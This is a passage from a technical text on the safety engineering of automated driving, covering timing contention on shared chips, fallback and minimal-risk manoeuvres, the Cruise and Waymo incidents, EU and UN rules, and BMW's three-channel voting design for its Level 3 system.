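The result for chosen bits shows how much harm a flip can do but doesn't measure how likely a harmful flip is. The random flips affected only sign bits, and Geissler and colleagues traced nearly all harmful weight flips to an exponent bit, so the result for random bits is less reassuring than it looks. Error-correcting memory would help against both chosen and random flips. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit in a stored word. If two bits flip, it normally detects the error but cannot repair it, and the computer could then reload the weights.

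A range check might miss some of these flips. For example, a flipped sign turns 0.4 into −0.4, which may be within the normal range. This rarely mattered in the classifiers, but openpilot's network outputs distances and lane positions, and a moderate error in these could steer the car wrongly.

### A monitor that finishes too late

Suppose the motorway car's monitor is a conventional program that calculates distances from a pair of cameras. It runs on its own processor core every 50 milliseconds and takes 25 milliseconds to finish when nothing else is running. The obstacle network runs on a GPU in the same chip, and the monitor and the network read from the same memory.

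Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this kind of contention on the NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and GPU share one memory. Typical robotics programs, including one that calculates distances from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model ran on the GPU. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same programs did not slow down. Applied to the monitor, these factors give:

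| | Alone | 1.7 times slower | 2.5 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 25 ms | 42.5 ms | 62.5 ms |
| 50 ms deadline | Met | Met | Missed by 12.5 ms |

The effect of a late run depends on how the software handles it. If the operating system stops each run at 50 milliseconds, the monitor produces no results while the network is busy. If unfinished work queues up, each run starts 12.5 milliseconds further behind schedule than the one before. After 80 runs, or five seconds, the monitor is reporting on images more than a second old, and the car has travelled 35 metres since the cameras took them. That delay uses up over a second of the 2.4 seconds available for the stopped lorry. The best choice is to skip to the newest images every time, which loses about three metres at most.

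Giving the monitor a higher priority does not help, because it already has its own core and is waiting for memory. Zhang and Ma reduced the number of GPU processing units the network could use from 48 to 8, the minimum allowed, with very little effect on the slowdown.

A watchdog can detect the problem. AUTOSAR's watchdog software can check how often a program reports that it is running, how long it takes between two checkpoints, and whether it passes its checkpoints in the right order. The second check would detect the 62.5-millisecond run, but not a monitor that hangs before the second checkpoint, because it measures the time only when the program reaches that checkpoint. Engineers therefore also need the first check.

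Detecting that the monitor is late does not identify the cause. AUTOSAR's operating system can also limit how long each program may run, but the time the monitor spends waiting for memory counts towards its limit. The operating system could therefore stop the monitor and leave the neural network running. The watchdog's strongest reaction, resetting the computer, would interrupt both.

Zhang and Ma's solution divides the network's work into groups of layers and pauses between them. A scheduler calculates how much time each processor task can spare before its deadline and lets the GPU read only as much data as that allows. In their tests, this kept missed deadlines within a target of 2 per cent. For a monitor that runs 20 times a second, 2 per cent is one miss every two and a half seconds. That may be acceptable if the monitor can skip a run safely, but the test results don't guarantee worst-case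 performance.

### Contention on other chips

The slowdown in the worked case may be too low. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports a 12-fold slowdown on an embedded chip where a common benchmark showed only a 1.3-fold slowdown. At 12-fold, the monitor would need 300 milliseconds. The paper adds that worse memory access patterns may remain undiscovered, so a test with the intended software does not establish an upper limit on the slowdown.

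Programs can also interfere with each other by sharing a clock speed. In *HiDVFS* (2026), a task with top priority and its own core on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX needed about 10 milliseconds of computing in every 50. The chip sets one clock speed for each group of four cores. When an unimportant program in the same group ran at the lowest speed, the important task took 183 milliseconds, about 18 times as long, and missed every deadline. Engineers can prevent this by running the two programs on cores in different groups.

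Two networks on one GPU can also slow each other down, which matters for designs with two learned channels. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested this by giving each network its own half of the GPU and counting how often one finished late as the other's workload grew. On a data-centre GPU with hardware partitions, which divide both the processing units and the memory, late results were rare but occurred with large networks. On a small Jetson Orin Nano, software could divide only the processing units. Running both networks took the chip to its power limit of about 20 watts, its clock fell to around half speed, and the networks were no longer isolated. A larger Jetson with a higher power limit kept them almost completely separate.

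Several remedies exist, each with a cost:

- **Exclusive access.** Only one program uses the GPU at a time. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) found that this can isolate programs from each other on the GPU, but some of them run more slowly.
- **Throttling.** The memory controller limits the GPU's traffic. In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore* (2023), this protected a program that tracked the vehicle's position. Stronger throttling protected it better but slowed the network, so the researchers chose the strongest setting at which the network still processed 20 images a second.
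- **Cache partitioning.** Each core gets its own part of the fast memory near the processor. On NVIDIA's Orin, some settings made the slowdown worse, and *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) attributes the weak protection to a further cache that all cores still share.
- **Quotas.** Hardware counts the interference each program causes and raises an alarm when one exceeds its share, as *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes. The operating system can then pause the program responsible instead of the one it has delayed.

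Other software can also interfere with the neural network, which matters when the network has an ASIL and the other software is only QM. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) describes simulations in which memory traffic from ordinary processor cores slowed a neural-network accelerator by a factor of up to 2.5. At the maximum slowdown, an obstacle-detection network that normally takes 40 milliseconds would take 100, which is the whole interval between images at ten images per second.

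For an ASIL D monitor, a separate small processor with its own memory seems better than any of these measures. It removes most of the contention instead of limiting it, and the rule-based monitors described earlier need little computing power. A monitor that processes camera or lidar data needs more, which makes this option more expensive.

### Intact messages with wrong contents

End-to-end protection adds a small header to each message. AUTOSAR's versions typically include a checksum to detect altered data, a counter to detect lost or repeated messages, and an identifier to detect messages from the wrong sender. The receiver also checks whether a new message has arrived in time. These checks cover the whole path from sender to receiver, so the software and wiring along it can have a lower ASIL.

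Neural networks exchange much larger blocks of data, called tensors. If one stage passes 256 feature maps of 80 by 45 values to the next, at two bytes per value, the tensor takes up about 1.8 MB. The AUTOSAR profile for long messages is designed for up to 4 kB, so this tensor would need 450 messages. Engineers could instead protect the whole tensor with one longer checksum, but calculating it for every image takes time and adds memory traffic.

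The receiver cannot tell from the header whether the data makes sense. If the network's output freezes but the sending program keeps adding a new counter value, every message passes the check. A new version of the first stage might also arrange or scale its values differently from the format the second stage requires. The receiver would accept that tensor unless engineers include the model's version in the identifier.

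Partitioning also does not detect wrong outputs. Suppose a neural network reports an empty lane when a lorry is standing in it. If it writes the report to its own memory, finishes on time and sends the report with a valid checksum, none of the defences reacts, because the network has not interfered with any other component.

A false report of an empty lane can still cause a cascading failure if the monitor relies on it, as the following-distance monitor does. ZVEI recommends plausibility checks on data that passes through QM software, but these checks cannot reject such a report if it is steady, so the monitor needs its own source of information about the road.

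### One network for several functions

Perception networks often use the same layers for several tasks, because edges and shapes are useful for all of them. Smaller groups of layers, called heads, then produce each task's output. Openpilot's network, for instance, estimates the lane's position, the movement of the vehicle ahead and the car's own path, and its outputs guide both speed and steering.

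The bit-flip experiment suggests how faults can spread in such a network. When Zhao and colleagues flipped bits chosen only to make the car accelerate, the car also left its lane in 32.5 per cent of runs. Flipping bits chosen to steer it to the left also led to an unsafe following distance in about 34 per cent. Shared weights may not be the only reason, since a car that speeds up in a bend can leave its lane even when the steering commands are correct.

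Suppose the motorway system's obstacle network gets a second head that reads speed-limit signs for a dashboard display. Finding obstacles is ASIL D and the display is QM. Memory protection cannot separate the two functions, because both need the same weights. No matter how the team divides the network into software units under ISO/PAS 8800, the shared layers belong to both functions.

Retraining a shared network to improve one task can make another worse, even when the hardware works perfectly. In a much simplified example, a shared layer doubles an input x, and the obstacle head reports an obstacle when the result exceeds 1, so it detects anything with x above 0.5. Developers then retrain the network to read signs better, and the layer now multiplies x by 1.6. The obstacle head has not changed, but it now reports an obstacle only when x exceeds 0.625, so it misses an obstacle with x = 0.6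 that it used to detect.

One of the team's three options is to apply the highest ASIL to the whole network, which follows directly from the coexistence rule. The sign reader then becomes part of an ASIL D component, and the team must renew the evidence for obstacle detection every time it improves the display. This makes sense if all the functions have similar ASILs and the team updates them together.

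**Separate networks** remove the shared weights, so retraining one cannot change the other, but they need more computing power. On the Orin Nano, Martín and colleagues found that a large image classifier could process 33 images a second with the whole GPU but only 18 with half of it. The networks still compete for memory and power, so the team has to deal with the timing problems described above.

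The third option is to **freeze the shared layers** and retrain only the sign-reading head. The obstacle head then receives the same values as before, and the team can check this by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images. The results should match exactly, but they might not if training also updates running averages that some layers store alongside their weights. Rebuilding the network for a particular chip can also change how results are rounded, because the build tools merge layers and choose the fastest way to calculate each one. The team has to measure the timing again too, since a larger sign-reading head could delay the obstacle result.

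For the motorway system, a separate obstacle network is the safest choice if the computer is powerful enough. Freezing the shared layers is a reasonable compromise for small updates to the display, but when the team later has to retrain those layers to improve obstacle detection, it must test every function again.

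## Safe states and fail-safe defaults

When a monitor detects a late result, a corrupted weight or an image unlike the training data, the car has to react. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors for learned models examine detection but not the reaction. In an ordinary car, the reaction is often to switch the function off.

### Switching off with a driver at the wheel

Adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If the radar fails, the software stops controlling the speed, sounds a chime and shows a message. The driver, who has been watching the road, takes over with the pedals. This is a safe state under ISO 26262, an operating mode without unreasonable risk after a failure. Its advantage is that the warning is the only part of the function that has to work for the car to stay in it.

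The Level 3 motorway system cannot reach a safe state at speed by switching itself off. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 36 metres every second with nobody steering. A driver who needs 10 to 15 seconds to take over would regain control after 360 to 540 metres. On a bend with a one-kilometre radius, a car that goes straight on is a metre off its line after 45 metres, or about 1.2 seconds.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that a car that simply stops when it detects a critical error could create a serious risk in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They conclude that the car must keep at least a reduced ability to drive until it reaches a better place to stop.

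### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

A *fail-safe* system stops performing its function after a fault and enters a safe state, as the cruise control does. A *fail-degraded* system keeps operating with reduced performance, for instance at a lower speed. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its function despite the fault.

People use the term "fail-operational" loosely. UL Solutions uses it for a vehicle with enough redundancy to continue full operation after a fault, typically through independent hardware, and lists fail-operational design among the topics that the third edition of ISO 26262 needs to cover. Törngren and colleagues require only a simpler channel that can stop the car within a limited time. Full operation costs much more because it requires a second system about as capable as the first. For a private car, the ability to stop safely is probably enough.

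ISO 26262 calls the period between the reaction to a fault and the safe state *emergency operation*. If the car cannot reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, it must have begun emergency operation by then, and engineers must specify how long it can continue without unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, uses the term more broadly, for any prompt action to prevent harm, including braking for an obstacle that appears suddenly when the car has no fault.

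Emergency operation normally ends in a *minimal risk condition*. The British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines this as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot complete a trip. Possible reasons include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, and a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The first version, from January 2020, required a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". The June 2020 version requires only that the condition be intended to reduce that likelihood.

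The weaker wording is more realistic, but it widens the gap between a minimal risk condition and a safe state. A car stopped in the left lane of an unlit motorway is stable and less likely to crash than one driving blind. The remaining risk may still be unreasonable, and then the car is not in a safe state. A team that names the minimal risk condition as its safe state therefore has to justify the places where the car might stop.

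### Choosing a default output

When a monitor rejects the motorway network's output, the planning software still needs an object list for its next cycle, so engineers must decide in advance what to give it.

On the motorway, defaulting to "obstacle" conflicts with Goal 2, and defaulting to "no obstacle" conflicts with Goal 1. In a car park at 10 km/h, "obstacle" is a good default because the car can stop gently in about a metre and the vehicles behind are slow.

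**Holding the last value** works for a gap of a few frames. The software can move each known object forward at its last measured speed. If a lorry ahead begins to brake at 8 m/s² just as the output is lost, its predicted position will be off by 0.4 metres after 0.3 seconds, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. The error grows with the square of the time, so engineers need a strict limit on how long the software may hold a value. Holding also misses any object that first comes into view during the gap.

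**Widening the margins** allows for this growing error. After one second, the planner could treat the lorry as 4 metres closer than predicted. It could also rely only on the stretch of road that the car saw was clear before it lost the output. Suppose that stretch is 200 metres long. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, which leaves the network 37 metres, or about one second, to recover before the car must brake. If the stretch is only 150 metres long, the car cannot stop within it at that rate, even if it brakes immediately. This rule does not guarantee safety, because another vehicle might move into the stretch in the meantime.

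**Slowing down** reduces the distance the car needs to see ahead. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 62 metres from 80 km/h, compared with 163 metres from 130 km/h. But slowing from 130 to 80 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes seven seconds and about 200 metres. This is suitable for gradual changes such as thickening fog, but too slow for a lorry 150 metres ahead. A car that is much slower than the traffic around it also becomes an obstacle.

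**Handing over to another channel** is the only one of these reactions that lets the car detect a new obstacle. The other channel must already be running when the car needs it and must be able to detect what the first one missed.

The best choice also depends on why the monitor rejected the output. Ferreira and colleagues describe software that removes haze or noise from an image so that the network can process it again, and systems that switch from a broken sensor to a spare. Neither helps when the network has no class for an object. They advise that the reaction in that case should not depend on getting a better output from the network. Image-cleaning software often uses a learned model, which needs its own safety argument.

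When only an object's class is in doubt, a simpler remedy is to report a more general class. If the network's output switches between "car" and "truck", the software can report "vehicle", since the self-driving car should brake for either. Keeping the object's history under a general class might have given the Uber test car in Tempe a usable track of the woman much earlier.

### The time budget at 130 km/h

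At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car covers about 11 metres while a monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect a problem and start the reaction. With a constant deceleration a, the car then needs

t = v / a = 36.1 / 4 ≈ 9 seconds

d = v² / (2a) = 36.1² / 8 ≈ 163 metres

to stop. The value of 4 m/s² is the one that the EU rules set as the aim for a stop of this kind. It is half of the full braking assumed in the earlier examples and gives the traffic behind more time to react.

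Other ways of stopping take longer. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until it begins to brake, and that each lane change takes five seconds:

| Reaction | Before braking | Total time | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane at once | 0.3 s | 9.3 s | 174 m |
| Give the driver 10 s, then stop in the lane | 10.3 s | 19.3 s | 535 m |
| Change lanes three times, then stop on the hard shoulder | 15.3 s | 24.3 s | 716 m |

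Throughout this time, the car must still be able to brake harder than 4 m/s². If a stopped lorry is 150 metres ahead when the problem occurs, a car that follows the first row of the table hits it at about 50 km/h. With full braking at 8 m/s², it would stop 58 metres short of the lorry. To meet Goal 1, the fallback must therefore be able to detect obstacles and brake hard, as well as carry out a gentle stop.

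The fallback computer is much more likely to have failed unnoticed before the manoeuvre than to fail during it. At a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, or one failure in a million hours, its chance of failing during a 24-second manoeuvre is about 7 in a billion. If the car tests the fallback only at the start of a trip, the chance that it has failed two hours later is 2 in a million, about 300 times as high.

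Frequent self-tests reduce this risk, provided the car acts on the result. One of the design principles of Törngren and colleagues is that the car must also go to a minimal risk condition when the fallback fails, even though the main system still works, because nothing would then be left to take over if the main system failed too.

### What has to keep working, and at what ASIL

The fallback must work until the car has stopped, and so must everything it needs to control the vehicle: a power supply, some knowledge of the lane, and the steering and brakes. Loss of control at motorway speed while the driver is not watching is rated S3, E4 and C3, so the requirement to keep control until standstill is ASIL D.

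Both channels depend on the steering, the brakes and the switch that selects the active channel, so these parts stay at ASIL D. Törngren and colleagues assume that designers can make the steering, brakes and power supply largely fault-tolerant, but not able to withstand some events, such as a flat tyre.

The table of permitted splits determines the fallback's level. If the main channel is only QM(D), the fallback must be D(D). A split into B(D) and B(D) is hard to justify because the main channel cannot safely stop the car alone once a monitor has rejected its perception, so the fallback should be ASIL D. Like a monitor that can brake the car, the fallback must also meet the ASIL C requirement of Goal 2.

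A learned model makes it difficult to fall back to a safe state because the fallback may need the same perception that the monitor has just rejected. Ferreira and colleagues cite the *neural simplex* design by Phan and colleagues, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a learned one behaves unsafely. They consider the idea highly valuable for perception but hard to implement, since few simple controllers can navigate traffic without learned perception. Many complex systems that rely on vision therefore fall back on a human driver or emergency braking.

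One way around the problem is for the software to save the course of the lane ahead regularly while the network still works. If a monitor then rejects the network, the fallback uses wheel-speed and rotation sensors to follow the saved path while braking to a standstill. This takes little code, and a team could develop it with the ordinary methods for ASIL D. Its accuracy is limited, because an error of half a degree in the car's direction puts the car 1.4 metres to one side after 163 metres. The fallback also cannot detect what is in the lane. A conventional radar would help with moving vehicles, but less with a stopped lorry.

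This fallback could stop the car in its lane but not move it to the hard shoulder. To change lanes and stop there, it would have to detect fast vehicles approaching from behind and find a free place. Reaching a safer stopping place generally requires more perception, but the car has the least perception available when it most needs such a place.

### Errors without a fault signal

Conventional diagnostics can recognise a broken wire within milliseconds because it produces a missing message or an impossible voltage. When a machine-learning component fails to detect a lorry, there is no such signal, so the 0.3 seconds in the time budget start only when a monitor has something to detect. In Törngren and colleagues' model of the vehicle, a car with an undetected error may crash, detect the error later, or return to normal without any intervention.

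Returning to normal matters especially for learned models, whose errors may last only a few frames. If each car started a full stop for every short error, and such errors happened once in 100 hours, the fleet of a million cars in the earlier example would make four million unnecessary motorway stops a year. A car that waited two seconds to see whether the error passed would travel 72 metres in that time.

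A sensible compromise is to increase the reaction in steps. The software might hold the last values for three frames, then reduce speed, and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the output has not recovered after one second. It should also count short gaps, because five in a minute suggest a lasting cause, such as low sun, even if each is harmless. Engineers can specify and test these rules exactly, but the right limits depend on how long the network's errors typically last.

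The decision to drive on afterwards is harder to specify. Under the EU rules, a car may leave the minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. A self-check can confirm that a loose connector works again. But if a network misread one scene, the self-check may find no fault, and the car could drive off and make the same mistake at the next similar scene.

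### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its order stated that the robotaxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) while trying to pull over.

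Cruise gave the technical cause in a November 2023 report to NHTSA on a recall of 950 vehicles. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is reasonable after a light scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. In this case, the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk dragged an injured person along the road. The car was already stationary, and no time limit forced it to move. Deciding whether to stay or move required knowing what the car had hit, and the software had misclassified the collision.

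After a crash, an output of "no person detected" should not be enough to let a car move. A safer rule would keep the car in place until a human, or a sensor with a view of the area under and around the car, confirms that the area is clear. This will sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a minor collision, but traffic can often be warned or diverted, whereas a person under the car has no protection.

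The usual hazard ratings could easily understate this danger. An analyst who took "person trapped under the car" as the driving situation might rate it S3, E1 and C3, which gives only ASIL A. The exposure rating is low because the situation is rare across all driving, even though it is not rare when a car has just hit a pedestrian and is about to pull over.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

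On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed.

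In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what happened to the cars in the queue. They waited, because the company had designed them to handle uncertainty cautiously. The filing gives the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Waymo detects the first signal outages, and its cars have no notable problems |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation clearly exceed the usual volume, and replies take longer |
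| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of cars to depots |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

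A stationary car can delay emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another car fully blocked a street and held up a fire crew. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

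The city had 42 reports of incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records, and that staff probably left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

Waiting for confirmation is a defensible default for one car at one dark signal. The design failed because the power cut was a common cause that put many cars into the same state at once, and all of them depended on the same group of remote workers. An analysis under ISO 26262 normally looks at one vehicle, so it could rate a two-minute wait as harmless and miss the effect of many cars waiting together. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which makes it hard to clear a street if the operator treats each car as independent.

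Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to make fewer of them. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will cross dark junctions without a human check, so the perception software must be right more often on its own. The delayed ambulance is a strong argument against the company's position that the event raised no safety issue for the regulator to address.

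### What the EU and UN rules require

The EU regulation of 2022 defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle must carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to reach it when a failure prevents the system from driving or when the vehicle reaches the limits of its operating conditions. The main requirements are these:

- The car must come to a full standstill in the safest possible place, taking traffic and the road into account.
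- It should aim for a deceleration demand of no more than 4.0 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure.
- It must signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights.
- If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for the performance that remains.

A remote operator may not drive the car, but after the manoeuvre may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes. Waymo's cars were waiting for a similar confirmation. The section on the minimal risk condition sets no limit on how long a car may stand in traffic.

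After a crash, the system must aim to stop the car and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Applied literally, this rule could encourage the mistake Cruise's software made, because the roadside might seem to be the safest possible place. A manufacturer can avoid that mistake by treating the place where the car has stopped as the minimal risk condition until someone has checked the surroundings. This reading fits the definition, but the rule would be better if it said so directly.

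These rules cover automated parking and driverless vehicles in defined areas or on fixed routes. Level 3 motorway systems fall under UN Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, as part of a move to allow such vehicles in unlimited numbers. The maximum speed is 30 km/h, from which a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about two seconds and nine metres. If the car sustains recognised damage, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. If a temporary positioning error makes it appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue as soon as the system has confirmed that it is still inside. The amendment has no matching provision for an obstacle detector that recovers after a few bad frames.

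The United Nations rules are newer and leave more to the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation No 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, so it can be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

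The UN texts use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which avoids suggesting that no lower risk was possible. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (a page from an online registry of vehicle rules), explains that the requirements state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake applied. Examples range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. An amendment proposed in May to the companion global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same figure as in the EU.

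When an automated driving system leaves its operating conditions, it must try to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a person who can take over. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrected a draft that had implied a lower standard for one of these two kinds of system.

This flexibility is sensible, because no single stopping place suits a tunnel, a city street and a motorway. It also leaves much of the safety argument to the manufacturer. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

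The monitoring has a gap here. Manufacturers must report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) is an April proposal on these reporting rules. It points out that manufacturers need not report when the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place (a term the regulation does not define) or comes into conflict with other road users on the way, so a car that stops in front of an ambulance could count as a success.

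## Complete vehicle architectures and their safety cases

A self-driving car needs most of these parts at once: learned channels, monitors, a fallback, and a component that decides which of them controls the brakes and steering. Designers arrange these parts in different ways, and the arrangement affects how the car responds when one channel misses a stopped lorry on the motorway or mistakes an overhead bridge for an obstacle in the lane.

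### A main channel with a monitor and a fallback

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the doer/checker/fallback design. The doer perceives the road and plans a path, and the checker evaluates the doer's results. A fault-tolerant selector then approves the doer's commands, rejects them, or hands control to a fallback that brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

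Suppose the doer fails to detect a lorry and plans to continue at 120 km/h. A checker with its own lidar can detect the lorry and reject the plan. The fallback then brakes, provided it also has information about the lorry.

The arrangement is much better at catching missed obstacles than false ones such as the bridge. If the doer brakes hard for the bridge, a checker that only looks for collisions ahead accepts the plan, because the lane is empty. The checker would need a rule against braking without cause, and would have to detect an empty lane reliably enough to overrule a braking command. If the checker itself mistakes the bridge for an obstacle, it rejects a good plan and the fallback stops the car on the motorway.

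*SafetyNet* (2021) places a rule-based fallback layer beside a learned planner. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent. The rules rejected paths that left the drivable surface or touched the predicted position of another road user, so they could not account for road users that the car had failed to detect.

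### Three channels and a vote

BMW's two-out-of-three vote among a camera, a radar and a lidar channel tolerates one channel missing an obstacle or reporting a false one. If the camera misses a lorry, the radar and lidar outvote it. If only the radar mistakes a bridge for an obstacle, its request has no effect.

The vote fails when two channels make the same mistake, as they might with the stopped lorry. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. If both discard the lorry, they outvote the camera's correct request two to one.

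Majority voting also needs a yes-or-no output from each channel. Three channels can place the lane edges in three different positions, which leaves no majority to follow.

### An end-to-end driver beside a conventional stack

Some newer cars run an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data into a planned path, alongside a conventional stack, which uses separate programs for perception, planning and control. If the network fails to detect a lorry, its planned path runs through the lorry, while the conventional stack plans to brake. The conventional stack also plans to brake if it mistakes a bridge for an obstacle, while the network's path continues ahead.

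These two cases look the same from the outside because in both, one channel commands hard braking and the other doesn't. With only two channels, neither has a majority. Always following the more cautious channel makes the car stop for the bridge as well as the lorry, while defaulting to the learned channel makes it ignore the bridge but hit the lorry. The selection rule therefore determines which safety goal the design protects, unless the selector has another source of information about the road.

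### Who decides when the channels disagree

In each arrangement, the commands pass through one element that chooses between them, called an arbiter, selector or voter. If it stays stuck on the main channel, even a perfect monitor and fallback cannot stop the car. If it switches without cause, the car may brake with a heavy lorry behind it. No other element compensates for these errors, so the arbiter must meet the highest ASIL of all the safety goals it serves.

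The required level for the motorway car is ASIL D. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) sets the same level for the logic that switches between normal and fallback operation. It also requires every possible sequence of steps in a switch-over to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval. In BMW's simplified example, the voter needs only ASIL B because the hazard it guards against is rated ASIL B.

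How hard an arbiter is to verify depends on what it has to judge. BMW's voter counts braking requests, and engineers can analyse such a small program automatically and run tests that execute every line and branch. An arbiter that picks the safer of two paths has to know where the obstacles are, so it has the same perception problem as the channels it judges. A team can move that judgement into a separate monitor and leave only a simple switch at ASIL D, but the switch will act on the monitor's judgement even when it is wrong, so the monitor needs its own safety argument.

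Disagreement is also common when nothing is wrong. Two sensors may give positions for the back of the same lorry that differ by half a metre. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several multi-channel designs, describes how harmless differences between different perception systems can trigger a switch to the fallback and stop the car. Combining both systems' estimates of the free road before planning reduces these stops but makes the car drive more cautiously all the time.

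### How BMW justified its first Level 3 system

Werling and colleagues developed their framework for BMW's traffic-jam system, the Personal Pilot L3, and BMW used the framework for the system's release and regulatory approval. Engineers measure how the parts of the system err and calculate how those errors affect the whole car. Werling and colleagues reject building the car first and then proving its safety by driving, which they call the "Approval Trap" because it would take a large fleet many years.

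BMW starts by defining an acceptable level of harm. Its criterion is a *positive risk balance*: the system must injure people less often per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, with an extra safety factor. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of driving, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour before the safety factor.

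The team then lists hazardous scenarios and decides what to do about each. A tree might fall between the car and the vehicle ahead, but this would cause severe injuries only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, less than half a per cent of the limit, so the team accepts the risk. Automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the team leaves them out of the product. The partly blocked lane needs a safety requirement. It occurs once every 50 hours, a car that did not react would always hit the stopped vehicle, and one such collision in ten would kill someone. If the team allows 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour for this scenario, the permitted probability of failure is

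10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is where the limit of five failures in ten million encounters comes from.

### Measuring how the sensors err

The design has the three voting channels described above, each with neural networks trained on separate data. Each channel tracks objects and requests braking when an object in the lane comes closer than a safe distance. The engineers describe each channel's uncertainty with a single number, the distance at which the channel first locates the stopped vehicle accurately enough.

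Werling and colleagues then look for conditions that change this distance. Their example has four candidates: how far the stopped vehicle sits to one side, its angle, the car's own speed, and rain. Changing one condition at a time takes 100 test runs and misses the effect of the angle. Testing all 16 combinations six times each takes 96 runs and finds it. The data came from a formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong one at high speed. The one-at-a-time tests missed the effect because they varied the angle only at low speed.

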